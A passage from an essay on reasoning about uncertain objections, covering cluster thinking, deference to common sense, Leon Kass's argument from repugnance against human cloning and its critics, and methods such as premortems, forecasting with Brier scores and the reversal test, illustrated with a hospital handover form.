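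Several readers pressed this objection in the comments. Robert Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who gives the space charity top marks for possible impact but still prefers its rival. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, but the decision doesn't change because the charity already had top marks. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often but fails in the cases that matter most. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, gave an example closer to a committee's work. On one side, an action would be weird, rude and against company policy. On the other, somebody can imagine how it would cause a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a method that would let the meltdown argument outweigh the others.

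Beckstead also tested a formula that Karnofsky had proposed for combining estimates, which divides each estimate by the square of its uncertainty. If one model puts the benefit of a bet at 1,000, give or take 10, and another puts it at 10,000, give or take 100, the combined estimate is

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089.

Yet the model with the higher figure almost rules out anything near 1,000. When two estimates are that far apart, at least one of the models must be badly wrong, and it would be better to find out which than to average the estimates. Owen Cotton-Barratt made much the same point in another comment, and it also applies to the hospital. If the trial finds no problem with the form but an experienced nurse does, the disagreement is worth investigating.

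Cluster thinking also makes it easy to avoid admitting defeat. When the manager answers one of the reviewer's objections, the reviewer can say that she has nine others. Helen Toner asked Karnofsky how to tell cluster thinking from rationalisation, and he replied that it is often not easy and that he had made the mistake in both directions. Beckstead suggested that people recheck their other arguments whenever someone refutes one of them.

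### Common sense as a starting probability

Bayes' rule specifies how to update probabilities on new evidence, but not where to start. Econlib (2005) credits the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid with the idea that people should start from common sense. Beckstead worked out a version of this in *Common sense as a prior* (2013). He would start from what a broad group of trustworthy people believe, choosing them by signs that most others would accept, such as success in work that depends on good judgement. Someone with unusual evidence may depart from the group's view if its members would probably agree after seeing that evidence.

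On this approach, losing an argument is often little reason to change your mind. Beckstead imagines an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution and debates the world's cleverest creationist. The student would lose badly but should hardly change his mind, because he already knew people on either side could out-argue him. The views of trustworthy people are much better evidence about evolution than how well he debates.

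Beckstead also pays more attention to what people conclude than to the reasons they give, and his best example is a folk remedy from Java. Villagers treated children with night blindness by dropping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, but did not regard this as part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which these children lacked. An efficient reformer who asked the villagers how the remedy worked would have kept the eye drops and stopped feeding the children the liver, which was what cured them. The manager may have made the same mistake with his form, which has a box for everything the nurses say they tell each other.

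But people usually tell the story of a custom like this because the custom turned out to work. Plenty of folk remedies do nothing, and their users would defend them the same way. Beckstead admits that some very successful people reject his advice, among them the investor Ray Dalio, who wrote that he never cared much about other people's conclusions, only about their reasoning. Anyone using this approach must also decide who counts as trustworthy. Experienced nurses may tell the committee that the talk is essential, while hospital managers may call it a waste of time.

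### Who else the policy protects

A creationist can use every one of these defences, saying that biologists are better debaters than he is, that he is surer of Genesis than of any premise about fossils, that the case for evolution is long, and that everyone he trusts agrees with him. Alexander concedes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. The defences are sound only when the belief they protect was already well founded, and people seldom know when their own beliefs are badly founded.

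Beckstead would reply that the creationist trusts the wrong people. This helps with creationism, but educated people have also been badly wrong about morality, for instance in opposing votes for women. Beckstead knows this problem well. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis is about the evidence that moral intuitions are mistaken.

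Explicit arguments have also led educated people into moral error. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics commented under Alexander's repost that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), eight of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed it. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, wrote no opinion explaining why. The student wondered whether Butler had just been lucky, and one case can't show otherwise. But always accepting the better argument would have given the wrong answer here, and so would deferring to eminent judges.

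When common sense improves, it is usually because somebody took an odd argument seriously. Alexander thinks that people who never learn helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. Karnofsky goes further and says that the world needs more sequence thinking than cluster thinking. Sequence thinking makes assumptions explicit, so other people can correct them, and it gives large numbers their full weight. He also thinks that people who rely on it ask naive questions at first but end up understanding a subject more deeply. At first, he resisted several ideas because they looked like naive chains of logic, but he later thought them extremely important. One was the claim that donations do much more good in poor countries than in rich ones. He uses sequence thinking to explore an idea and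 cluster thinking to make the final choice.

This division of labour requires people to keep examining arguments that they aren't ready to act on. Alexander later defended this requirement strongly in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, where he began with his teenage belief in a theory about Atlantis and attacked what he saw as a refusal to look at fringe arguments at all. In a calmer follow-up he quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who saw some truth on the other side because cranks email him every day about P versus NP, a famous problem in computing. Nobody has time to examine every argument, and hospital committees have less time for it than Aaronson does.

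Philosophers are having a similar argument about deference. Neil Levy holds that societies would improve people's beliefs more by giving them better sources of information than by teaching everyone critical thinking. Simpson and Handfield (2025) criticised the theory behind this, and Levy replied that he does not want anyone to defer uncritically. He and his critics agree that the sources should be improved. In the hospital, that could mean getting results from a ward the manager didn't choose, which would help the reviewer more than practice in debating him.

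A result like that would also address the objection of a cluster thinker who sees no flaw in an argument but won't give it much weight. Karnofsky says the way to persuade such a person is to make the argument less uncertain, for example with a different kind of evidence that supports the same conclusion. Repeating that nobody has found a mistake won't persuade them.

The committee might also try the form again without waiting for the reviewer to agree. Beckstead thinks his case for common sense is weakest when an unconventional idea could do a lot of good, would do little harm if it failed, and could soon be seen to work or fail. A second ward could use the form for three months and go back to talking within a day if patients suffered. This would fairly test whether nurses fill in the form and read it, but not whether junior nurses learn less over five years. If that is what worries the reviewer,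 a good result gives her no reason to change her mind about it.

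## Is repugnance at a new technology a reason against it?

The hospital can try its form on a second ward and go back to talking if patients suffer. Nobody can try out human cloning like that, because the result would be a child. When scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly, people had to judge human cloning before anyone had done it, and many of them simply called it revolting. The American bioethicist Leon Kass thought they should trust this reaction. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an expanded version of a magazine article from the year before, argued roughly as follows:

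1. Most people find the prospect of cloning a human being repugnant.
2. People are right to trust their revulsion at incest between father and daughter, or at eating human flesh, although nobody can give an argument fully adequate to it.
3. So revulsion is not suspect merely because the person who feels it cannot fully justify it.
4. Repugnance at cloning is of the same kind. People feel it because cloning violates things they rightly value, and not because it is strange or new.
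5. Widespread repugnance of this kind is evidence of a real wrong, and it stands until someone rebuts it.
6. So defenders of cloning must show that the repugnance is only timidity or superstition.
7. They have not shown this.
8. So the law should ban human cloning.

Kass also admits that "revulsion is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. Admitting that revulsion isn't an argument weakens his case less than it seems to, because revulsion could still be evidence, just as a thermometer reading can be good evidence that a child is ill. Kass treats revulsion as evidence and adds a presumption in its favour, so his critics have to show that the evidence is poor or that it doesn't deserve the presumption.

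### Incest, cannibalism and people who run out of reasons

Kass's list of horrors includes rape and murder, which are poor examples of wrongs that argument can't fully explain, because anyone can say why they are wrong. Kass might reply that the explanation doesn't convey the horror, but defenders of cloning are asking only for an argument that shows cloning is wrong, and it could do that without making anyone shudder.

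Incest between consenting adults and eating someone already dead are better examples, since they have no obvious victim. Kass distrusts people who explain the wrongness of incest by the genetic risks of inbreeding alone. The philosophers Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, think inbreeding may well explain the repugnance. On their account, repugnance works as a rule of thumb that stops people having inbred children, and people still feel it when no child could result.

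Psychologists have studied how people defend such verdicts. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong. An interviewer then countered their reasons with details from the story. If a student cited the risk of a deformed child, for example, the interviewer could point out that the siblings had used contraception. Many students gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*.

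The experiment suggests that people can hold firm moral views they cannot defend, which supports Kass in one respect, but it does not show that those views are right. May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, notes that being unable to explain a judgement need not make it suspect, since English speakers can hear that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical without knowing why. But grammar depends largely on what speakers accept, whereas a whole society can be wrong about a moral question such as who may marry whom.

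In 2015 the psychologists Royzman, Kim and Leeman found that most people who seemed dumbfounded in these interviews did have reasons, and had never believed the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed. If so, the interviewer had rejected their reasons without answering them.

This finding helps ordinary opponents of cloning more than it helps Kass. People can sensibly doubt a story in which incest does no harm, and they have at least as much reason to doubt a promise that a new technology will do none. But such an objection rests on a fear of harm that other people can examine, so it can be explained without supposing a wisdom beyond reason.

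Cillian McHugh and his colleagues replied in 2020 that when people agree with a reason a researcher offers them, this is weak evidence that they based their judgment on it. They looked for people who also mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently. For instance, someone who condemns incest because it might cause harm should object to the same risk in other acts. Few people met both criteria, and the researchers concluded that dumbfounding is real.

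If they are right, some people do hold judgments that their stated reasons don't support. Kass's argument requires such people, but it also requires their judgments to be reliable, which none of these experiments measured. Researchers could compare the Belgian doctors' gut feelings with what later happened to the children, but nobody has a similar record of which apparently harmless acts are really wrong.

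### Whether disgust produces the verdict

The interviews also don't show that disgust caused the verdicts. May points out that the researchers asked only how much the acts "bothered" people. Perhaps people feel disgusted because they already think an act is wrong, in which case their disgust is no extra evidence that the act is wrong.

Other psychologists have induced disgust directly, with foul smells, unpleasant films or hypnosis, and then asked for moral judgements, but the effects were small. In one hypnosis experiment, people made to feel disgust rated an act's wrongness at 14 out of 100 on average, and the others rated it at 2.7, so both groups still thought the act was fine. May concludes that disgust affects moral judgement much as tiredness does, and deserves no more weight.

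That goes further than the experiments support. A smell in the room has nothing to do with the act people are judging, so its small effect is poor evidence about disgust at the act itself. Kass could also drop the appeal to disgust and still rely on intuition, since he writes that people both "intuit and feel" the violation.

May raises a more damaging objection to the first step of Kass's argument, with data that challenge the idea that disgust at such technologies is widespread. Disapproval of them is widespread. In a 2014 Gallup poll, only 13 per cent of Americans called human cloning morally acceptable. But people can disapprove of cloning because they fear for the child, without feeling revulsion.

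### Disgust as a way of excluding people

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would keep disgust out of the law however common it is. She argues that people are uneasy about their own animal bodies and project this unease onto others. Majorities have found Jews, women, gay people and members of other races disgusting, and have used that disgust to justify treating them as inferior. Nussbaum prefers to rely on indignation, which responds to a harm or a wrong that the indignant person can usually explain to others.

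Kass's essay blames the acceptance of cloning partly on feminism, the gay rights movement and divorce, and calls the clone "the ultimate 'single-parent child'". These remarks make it harder for him to say that he objects to a procedure and not to a class of people. A law based on revulsion at cloning might also encourage revulsion at cloned children. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Kass, rejects a similar charge about earlier technologies, and maintains that critics of test-tube babies never encouraged anyone to stigmatise the children. That may be true, but the critics could not control how other people used the revulsion.

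The history Nussbaum recounts is a strong reason not to let disgust settle how the law treats people, but a weaker reason to ignore disgust at a procedure. Explicit arguments have also been used to defend wrongs, such as compulsory sterilisation. Unlike disgust, though, an argument has premises that a critic can check. Eckl and Deininger (2024), in *A Tempered Rationalism for a Tempered Yuck Factor*, quote other bioethicists who warn that anyone who trusts their own moral intuitions without a rational basis may have no grounds for rejecting the intuitions of people who condone slavery.

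### A list of things that used to be disgusting

In a 2009 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Kass concedes far more than he realises in his admission about yesterday's repugnances. Caplan lists other things that have disgusted people, including vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections, religious toleration, interracial marriage and Indian food. He concludes that repugnance is "habitually unreliable" and would discount it in four situations: when the thing is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body, when other people encourage the feeling, and when people easily get used to the thing. He thinks human cloning fits all four.

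Caplan's list of false alarms cannot show how reliable repugnance is, because it leaves out the cases in which repugnance was right. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that one new medical practice in ten is seriously wrong, and that people find 90 per cent of the wrong ones repugnant and 60 per cent of the others. There would be six false alarms for every true one, so Caplan would have many examples to list. Repugnance would still be evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and would raise the chance that a practice was wrong from 10 per cent to about 14.

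Some of Caplan's tests are better than others. Caplan, who admits that he feels faint at the sight of a syringe, is right to discount squeamishness about blood. One of his readers complained that he was confusing squeamishness with moral repugnance, but another replied that interracial marriage had aroused moral repugnance too. His test of whether other people encouraged the repugnance would rule out too much, because parents also teach their children to be disgusted by cruelty.

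Whether people get used to something is the worst of the four tests, since people once got used to slavery. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's murderer Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything. Another reader suggested looking at whether repugnance grows as people learn more, as it often does with industrial slaughterhouses. This test is better because it distinguishes learning about something from merely ceasing to notice it.

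An identical twin wrote in to say that clones already exist and nobody recoils from him. This is a good reply to anyone who finds genetic copies horrifying in themselves. But, as another reader pointed out, twins start life together, while a clone would grow up after someone else had already lived with the same genes. Kass worries that parents would expect the child to repeat that life. The New Atlantis, which accuses Caplan of misrepresenting Kass, reprints a passage in which Caplan says he would like to clone himself and is confident that the boy would be delighted, "because I would love to be raised by me." Caplan may well be right, but this is the kind of expectation that worries Kass.

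### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is the hardest case for Kass. He argued in 1972 that such technologies would weaken the support biological parenthood gives to marriage. The first "test-tube baby" was born in England in 1978. By about 2010, according to the teaching notes *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, assisted reproduction accounted for more than 50,000 American births a year, or over 1 per cent of the total. Caplan thinks anyone who sees happy parents holding such a baby can see how foolish the first reaction was.

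Kass's eight steps would have made about as strong a case against IVF in 1977. Many people found it repugnant, it interfered with how human beings come into the world, and its defenders could not yet show that it was harmless. If governments had banned it on those grounds, the healthy births that changed people's minds would not have happened.

Kass has two replies. He thinks cloning is essentially different, since even a child conceived in a laboratory from donated sperm has a genetic father and mother. He also thinks that people sometimes discover a precedent was bad only when they see where it leads. Opponents of IVF had warned that others would use it to justify cloning, and its defenders had answered that they could tell the two apart. Then the law professor John Robertson defended cloning by arguing that people already reproduced artificially.

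The opponents correctly predicted what people would argue, but contrary to their expectations, societies have so far accepted IVF without going on to accept cloning. Almost half a century after the first IVF birth, *Pure Cloning* (Takala and Häyry, 2025) still describes human cloning as something that will be safe enough to test "sooner or later".

The happy parents are good evidence against the fear that IVF children would be damaged or unloved, but much weaker evidence against Kass's fear that parents would come to see children as products. He thought this had begun to happen with IVF and the genetic testing of embryos. People who no longer mind IVF may have learned that the first fear was mistaken and stopped thinking about the second.

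### Why revulsion was not enough

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whom Scientific American's *Making Human Hamburgers* credits with the phrase "yuck factor", objects that revulsion alone does not settle the matter. In *What If Anything Is Wrong with Cloning a Human Being?*, Caplan (2003) predicts that cloning will be a "side show" of human reproduction, because people lose interest once they understand what it can and cannot do. If he is right, some of the revulsion comes from a mistake about what cloning is. Kass partly agrees, and notes that a clone of the actor Mel Gibson would be born hairless and toothless like any other baby.

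Kass also gives reasons other than revulsion. He argues that the first attempts to clone a person would be unethical experiments on children who could not consent. The Scottish team had transferred 277 nuclei into sheep's eggs to get a single lamb. He also argues that a cloned child would be the twin of her own parent, which would confuse her other family ties, and that cloning gives parents a control over their children that they ought not to have.

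One of Kass's arguments is that defenders of cloning are inconsistent. They say that a person's genes are not his identity, but they also insist that nobody should be cloned without consent. If a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson, Kass asks, what could Gibson object to? A defender could answer that Gibson might not want a child he never agreed to have, and that he might object for the same reason if someone stole his sperm and used it to conceive one.

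In Washington, the safety argument persuaded the widest range of people. A national commission recommended a ban in 1997 because cloning was not yet safe, and wanted Congress to revisit the matter within three to five years. Kass later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, whose staff paper *The Ethics of "Reproductive" Cloning* (2002) reports that some members defended the moral weight of an "instinctive" revulsion, while others called any attempt a reckless experiment. Walen's *Cloning for Research and Therapy, Not to Produce Children* (2002) reported that in July every member backed a ban on cloning to produce children. People could support that ban whether or not they felt revulsion.

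Kass saw that the safety objection disappears once the technique works. Opponents would then need his other arguments, which are much more controversial. He defends them as well as he can in his essay, so in practice he did what Arthur Caplan asks for, although he denied that he had to.

### Letting disgust start an inquiry

In 2003 the British philosopher Mary Midgley defended the yuck factor without claiming, as Kass did, that some of its wisdom lies beyond reason. As Eckl and Deininger explain, she held that people who call a technology disgusting or unnatural are making "real objections that can be spelled out" and weighed against other considerations. People who recoil from genetic engineering, for example, may be objecting to an attack on the idea of a species. Eckl and Deininger add that this idea carries useful information, for instance that an animal within its species' normal bounds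 can usually thrive without constant human help. Few people could list all this on the spot, so they feel the objection before they can explain it.

Midgley also accepted that the feeling can be a mistake, and gave the example of a horror of cats. She differs from Kass most over people who don't share the feeling. Kass can do little for them except try to make them feel it too. Midgley thought that anyone with a normal range of emotions could understand the objection once somebody had worked it out, and could then disagree with it.

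Eckl and Deininger try this approach on the Belgian Blue, a breed of cattle with far more muscle than other cows and thick veins that show under the skin. Vets deliver more than 90 per cent of the calves by caesarean section, and some calves have tongues so large that they struggle to suckle. A visitor who finds the animal disgusting may be reacting to the veins, which are no reason to condemn the breed, or to the fact that people deliberately breed cows that can seldom give birth unaided, which is a serious reason.

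The example is a little too easy, because anyone who read the vets' records could object to the caesareans without feeling disgusted. Disgust also misses some harmful breeding. Many pugs struggle to breathe because people have bred them to have flat faces, yet many people find them adorable. A society that waited for disgust before investigating animal breeding would therefore overlook pugs, even if it investigated the cattle.

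Roache and Clarke, who write about using medicine to enhance healthy people, reach a similar position. They replace Kass's slogan with "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance", and suggest that an intuition may be misleading if, for example, it clashes with a person's other beliefs or concerns a situation far from everyday life. They also think that fears of enhancement come partly from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, because people tend to overestimate the probability of whatever comes easily to mind. A Google search for the title in 2007 returned about 21 million results, and hardly anyone had heard of a happier alternative.

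They also treat difficulty in articulating a judgement as a warning sign. This is unfair to Kass, whose argument is about such judgements. It is also a poor sign, since people recognise faces well without being able to say how.

Roache and Clarke also put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. They argue that people in liberal societies expect the state to leave competent adults alone unless it has a compelling reason to interfere, usually harm to others. That is a sensible starting point when an adult wants to take a drug to improve their own memory, but it is less helpful with cloning, which creates another person who has no say in it.

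Some defenders of repugnance reply that their critics rely on intuitions too. Giubilini (2015) describes this strategy in *Don't Mind the Gap*. It starts from the claim that no moral view rests on reasons alone. That is probably true, since someone who thinks suffering is bad would struggle to prove it. But it shows only that people need some intuitions, and repugnance at cloning may not be one they need.

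The conservative writer Yuval Levin, whom Roache and Clarke quote, raises a more practical worry. He thinks that a taboo loses its authority once people start listing its pros and cons in public, so an inquiry could destroy a sound taboo before anyone had found the reason for it. The students who gave up on brushing their teeth after one hostile essay suggest that he has a point, though the taboo on cannibalism has survived discussion in many philosophy seminars. Despite his worry, Levin concludes that conservatives in a democracy have to argue their case. Roache and Clarke agree, because they expect repugnance to fade as people get used to a technology, and those who refused to argue would then have nothing left to support their objection.

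On this middle view, disgust is a *review trigger*, which starts an examination but doesn't decide its outcome. The examination may find nothing. Eckl and Deininger think that someone who cannot trace her horror of cats to anything should grow suspicious of that horror. This seems right, because she can easily find out what cats do. Cloning is harder to examine, because nobody can study how a girl gets on with a mother who is also her genetic twin until such a girl exists.

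The decision then depends heavily on what people would lose by waiting. Suppose again that repugnance raises the chance that a technology is seriously wrong from 10 per cent to 14. If wrongly allowing cloning would do seven times as much damage as wrongly banning it, a ban is justified once that chance exceeds 12.5 per cent, so the repugnance is just enough to justify one. That ratio is plausible if Arthur Caplan is right that hardly anyone will want to clone themselves. Banning IVF would have done far more harm, because it was the only way many couples could have a child of their own. If wrongly banning IVF would have been as serious as wrongly allowing it, the threshold would have been 50 per cent, far above 14.

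## How can an inarticulate objection be turned into an argument?

Someone who examines a feeling, whether disgust at cloning or unease about a form, has to produce something that other people can discuss. The philosopher Michael Gilbert thinks the feeling can already be part of an argument. Besides logical, emotional and physical arguments, he recognises *kisceral* ones, which rely on intuition, and he counts religious and mystical experience as kisceral too. He coined the word from the Japanese *ki*, meaning energy or life-force.

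Gilbert (2010), in *Reason & Intuition*, argues that nobody can do without intuitions, because every chain of reasons has to end somewhere. Even mathematicians have to choose axioms, and they argued over Euclid's fifth postulate because it seemed less obvious than the other four.

Gilbert wants to accept intuitions such as "1 + 1 = 2" and reject others, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years' bad luck. He admits that any test for telling them apart will itself rest on intuition. His tests mostly concern how someone holds an intuition. A reasonable person accepts that she could be wrong, lets others try to persuade her, faces the consequences of her view and deals with contrary evidence.

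In *On the Kisceral Mode of Argumentation*, Tindale (2022) retells Gilbert's example of someone who fails these tests. A sage tells a pupil to look into his soul for proof of a doctrine, and when the pupil finds nothing, the sage replies that he hasn't looked deep enough. The reviewer would make the same mistake if she told every doubting nurse to come back after a few more years on the wards. But the tests are better at identifying dogmatists than people who are open-minded but wrong.

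Stricter theorists accept a premise only if other people can inspect it, which would exclude the reviewer's unease. Godden (2022), in *Logics for “Non-Logical” Argumentation*, is less strict. He agrees that people can communicate reasons without words, but he wants them to state the rules that connect a reason with a conclusion, so that they can hold one another to those rules. If nobody can state such rules for intuition, he doubts that it is a way of arguing.

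Tindale would put the burden of proof on those who doubt a reported intuition. He treats the report as a kind of testimony, which people have no grounds to question unless it is implausible. That seems too generous, because a reviewer who feels uneasy about a plan can testify only to her unease, not to a fault in the plan.

Tobia (2015), in *Philosophical Method and Intuitions as Assumptions*, suggests that philosophers use intuitions as assumptions, which they invite others to accept and later reasons can strengthen or weaken. This would work for "nurses learn things by asking questions", which most people will grant, but not for "something is wrong with the plan", because that is what the committee is trying to decide. The reviewer needs a further premise that connects her feeling with the plan. The committee can inspect that premise even if it can't inspect the feeling, which should partly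 satisfy Godden.

### Arguments that leave the feeling unexplained

One such premise concerns the objector's track record:

1. The reviewer is uneasy about this plan.
2. Plans that made her uneasy have failed much more often than plans that did not.
3. This plan is of the same kind as those.
4. So this plan is more likely to fail than the committee would otherwise think.

The manager can refute this by showing that her record is no better than chance or concerns a different kind of plan. People abuse the argument by compiling the record from memory after they know how everything turned out, and by counting successes that nobody could check. Tindale's example of a trusted intuition is Socrates, who relied on an inner voice because it had guided him well before. The voice only ever warned him against things, so when it was silent on the day of his trial, he concluded that his death sentence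 could not be as serious as it looked. Nobody can check that conclusion, so it should not be counted as one of the voice's successes.

The objector can also appeal to agreement among independent judges. Suppose two other nurses read the plan without knowing what the reviewer thought, and both feel uneasy. If each nurse's unease has the likelihood ratio of 3.1 borrowed earlier, and the plan had a 5 per cent chance of being bad to begin with, the odds become

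0.053 × 3.1 × 3.1 × 3.1 ≈ 1.57,

which is a probability of about 61 per cent. Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the nurses' mistakes are unrelated. If all three simply dislike paperwork, the second and third opinions add nothing and the figure stays at 14 per cent, so the manager can refute the argument by finding a shared source.

People usually abuse this method by asking colleagues until enough of them agree. Suppose half of all nurses feel uneasy about a bad plan and 16 per cent about a good one, which gives a ratio of 3.1. If the reviewer asked nine colleagues and only two shared her unease, the seven who felt none outweigh the three who did, including her. The chance that the plan is bad is then about 4 per cent, slightly lower than before anyone spoke. If she mentions only the two who agreed with her, she makes weak evidence for the plan look like strong evidence against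 it.

A gut feeling may prompt someone to look up how similar proposals turned out, but an argument from that record doesn't depend on the feeling. Suppose the hospital has replaced a conversation with paperwork twelve times and gone back to talking in seven of those cases. If nothing important distinguishes the new plan from those twelve, it will probably fail too. *Planning 101*, a guide posted on LessWrong, notes that such records are mainly useful for correcting an estimate, but can also show where earlier projects got stuck.

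The manager can refute this argument only by finding a difference that matters, for example that the seven failures all used paper and his form is electronic. Both sides can abuse this kind of argument by choosing a convenient category. The reviewer puts the plan in the category "conversations replaced by paperwork", while the manager puts it in "digital improvements", nine tenths of which succeeded. They would do better to agree on the category before either looks up the figures.

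An objector can also argue by analogy, starting from a case that everyone agrees was bad. Suppose the hospital once stopped laboratory staff from telephoning doctors about odd results and made them tick a box instead, and several patients suffered. The reviewer can argue that the laboratory plan was bad because nobody could ask what a tick meant, and that the handover form has the same fault. The analogy fails if the harm had another cause, such as the box being on a page nobody opened. People abuse analogies when they pick a case because it is horrifying rather than because it is similar. Anyone who compares a plan to a notorious atrocity should have to say which feature made the atrocity wrong and show that the plan shares it.

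The English writer G. K. Chesterton described another argument in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer tells him to "go away and think", and that he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain what it was for. This argument, known as *Chesterton's fence*, has three premises when applied to the handover: people usually set up an arrangement to solve some problem, the manager doesn't know what problem the spoken handover solved, and the problem may return if he abolishes it. The conclusion is only that he should find out what the handover was for before abolishing it.

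He can meet the demand by finding the reason and showing that it no longer applies, or by showing that there never was one. Perhaps the shifts overlap by twenty minutes because of an old bus timetable, and the nurses filled the time by talking. The talk may still have become useful in ways nobody planned, much as the Javanese villagers cured night blindness with a meal they did not regard as medicine. So it helps to ask what an arrangement does now as well as why it began. Defenders of the old way can abuse the rule by demanding a history that nobody wrote down and rejecting every answer as incomplete. A deadline for the search would prevent this.

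### Finding out what the feeling is about

None of these arguments gives the manager much to fix. To identify something fixable, the reviewer has to find out what she is reacting to. She can start by imagining changes to the proposal, one feature at a time, until the feeling goes away.

Philosophers turn inarticulate objections into arguments by comparing imaginary cases. Tindale recalls the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think it is better to divert it. Judith Jarvis Thomson compared this with pushing a very large man off a bridge to stop the trolley, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. Since one person dies and five live in both cases, people must be responding to something other than the number of deaths. Philosophers can look for it among the differences between the two cases, though the comparison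 doesn't show whether it matters morally.

The reviewer could imagine the form with a phone call added, used only on day shifts, or under a different manager's name. She should write down how uneasy each version makes her before trying to explain the differences, because people who have to explain a feeling easily invent reasons for it.

Another technique is to imagine that the plan has already failed. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, calls this a *premortem*, in which the team asks what *did* go wrong rather than what *might*. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons are listed. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Klein wanted to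 make it safe for worried people to speak. On one military project, someone who had previously said nothing used the exercise to point out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field.

The best-known figure for the premortem's effect is misleading. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the 1989 experiment behind this claim gave about 30 per cent more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

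Collins also describes better evidence from a 2016 study, in which teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics judged that teams using premortems found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams using ordinary brainstorming. The premortem teams were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

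Most other researchers have measured confidence instead. In a 2010 experiment with 178 students, a premortem lowered confidence in a plan for a flu outbreak about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53 students judging a plan for a computer security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, they found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and a premortem will probably lower confidence in good plans too.

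It is also unclear how often people act on what a premortem turns up. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams designing computer games came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure each. Many reasons concerned games that were too complicated, yet few teams simplified theirs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Premortems reduced their overconfidence but made them more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

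In government, a premortem can damage a sound plan. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that news of the exercise may leak and undermine support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken the strategy or delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They have therefore held premortems quietly, among trusted people and without a written record. The secrecy protects the plan from its opponents, but the lack of a record makes it hard to check later whether the worries were justified.

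People who are told that a plan has failed will nearly always think of reasons why, whether the plan is good or bad. The reviewer therefore can't count a long list of reasons as evidence against the form. She has to check whether the most plausible ones are true.

One way is to turn the worry into a dated forecast. Almost any result could fit the claim "The form will harm communication", so the reviewer could instead predict that "if a second ward uses the form, staff will file at least five reports of missing information by 31 March". The reviewer and the manager should each give a probability for that forecast and agree in advance who will count the reports.

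The reviewer and the manager can score their forecasts with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. If the reviewer said 30 per cent and the manager said 5, she scores 0.49 and he scores about 0.90 if the reports come in, but she scores 0.09 and he scores 0.0025 if they don't. One forecast proves little, but twenty would give her a track record, which few objectors have. The method doesn't suit every objection. Kass thought it wrong for parents to have so much control over a child's genes, and he could think so even if every cloned child turned out happy.

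### The reversal tests

The reviewer may simply prefer what she is used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call an irrational preference of this kind *status quo bias*. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

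Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe, affordable genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. Some critics fear that cleverer people would be more easily bored, or better at inventing weapons. The *reversal test* goes as follows:

1. Someone thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would have good consequences.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is better than those just above and just below it.
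4. She then has to explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on the claim that people are unlikely to be at a level of intelligence that is better than the levels just above and below it. Intelligence could have settled at any of a great many levels, and only a few of them can be better in this way.

Kass's council came close to applying the test to ageing. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but said it would not favour shorter lives either. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council never explained why the present lifespan should be about right. They think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test, because he opposes genetic enhancement for giving parents more control over their children and also seems to think that parents already have too much.

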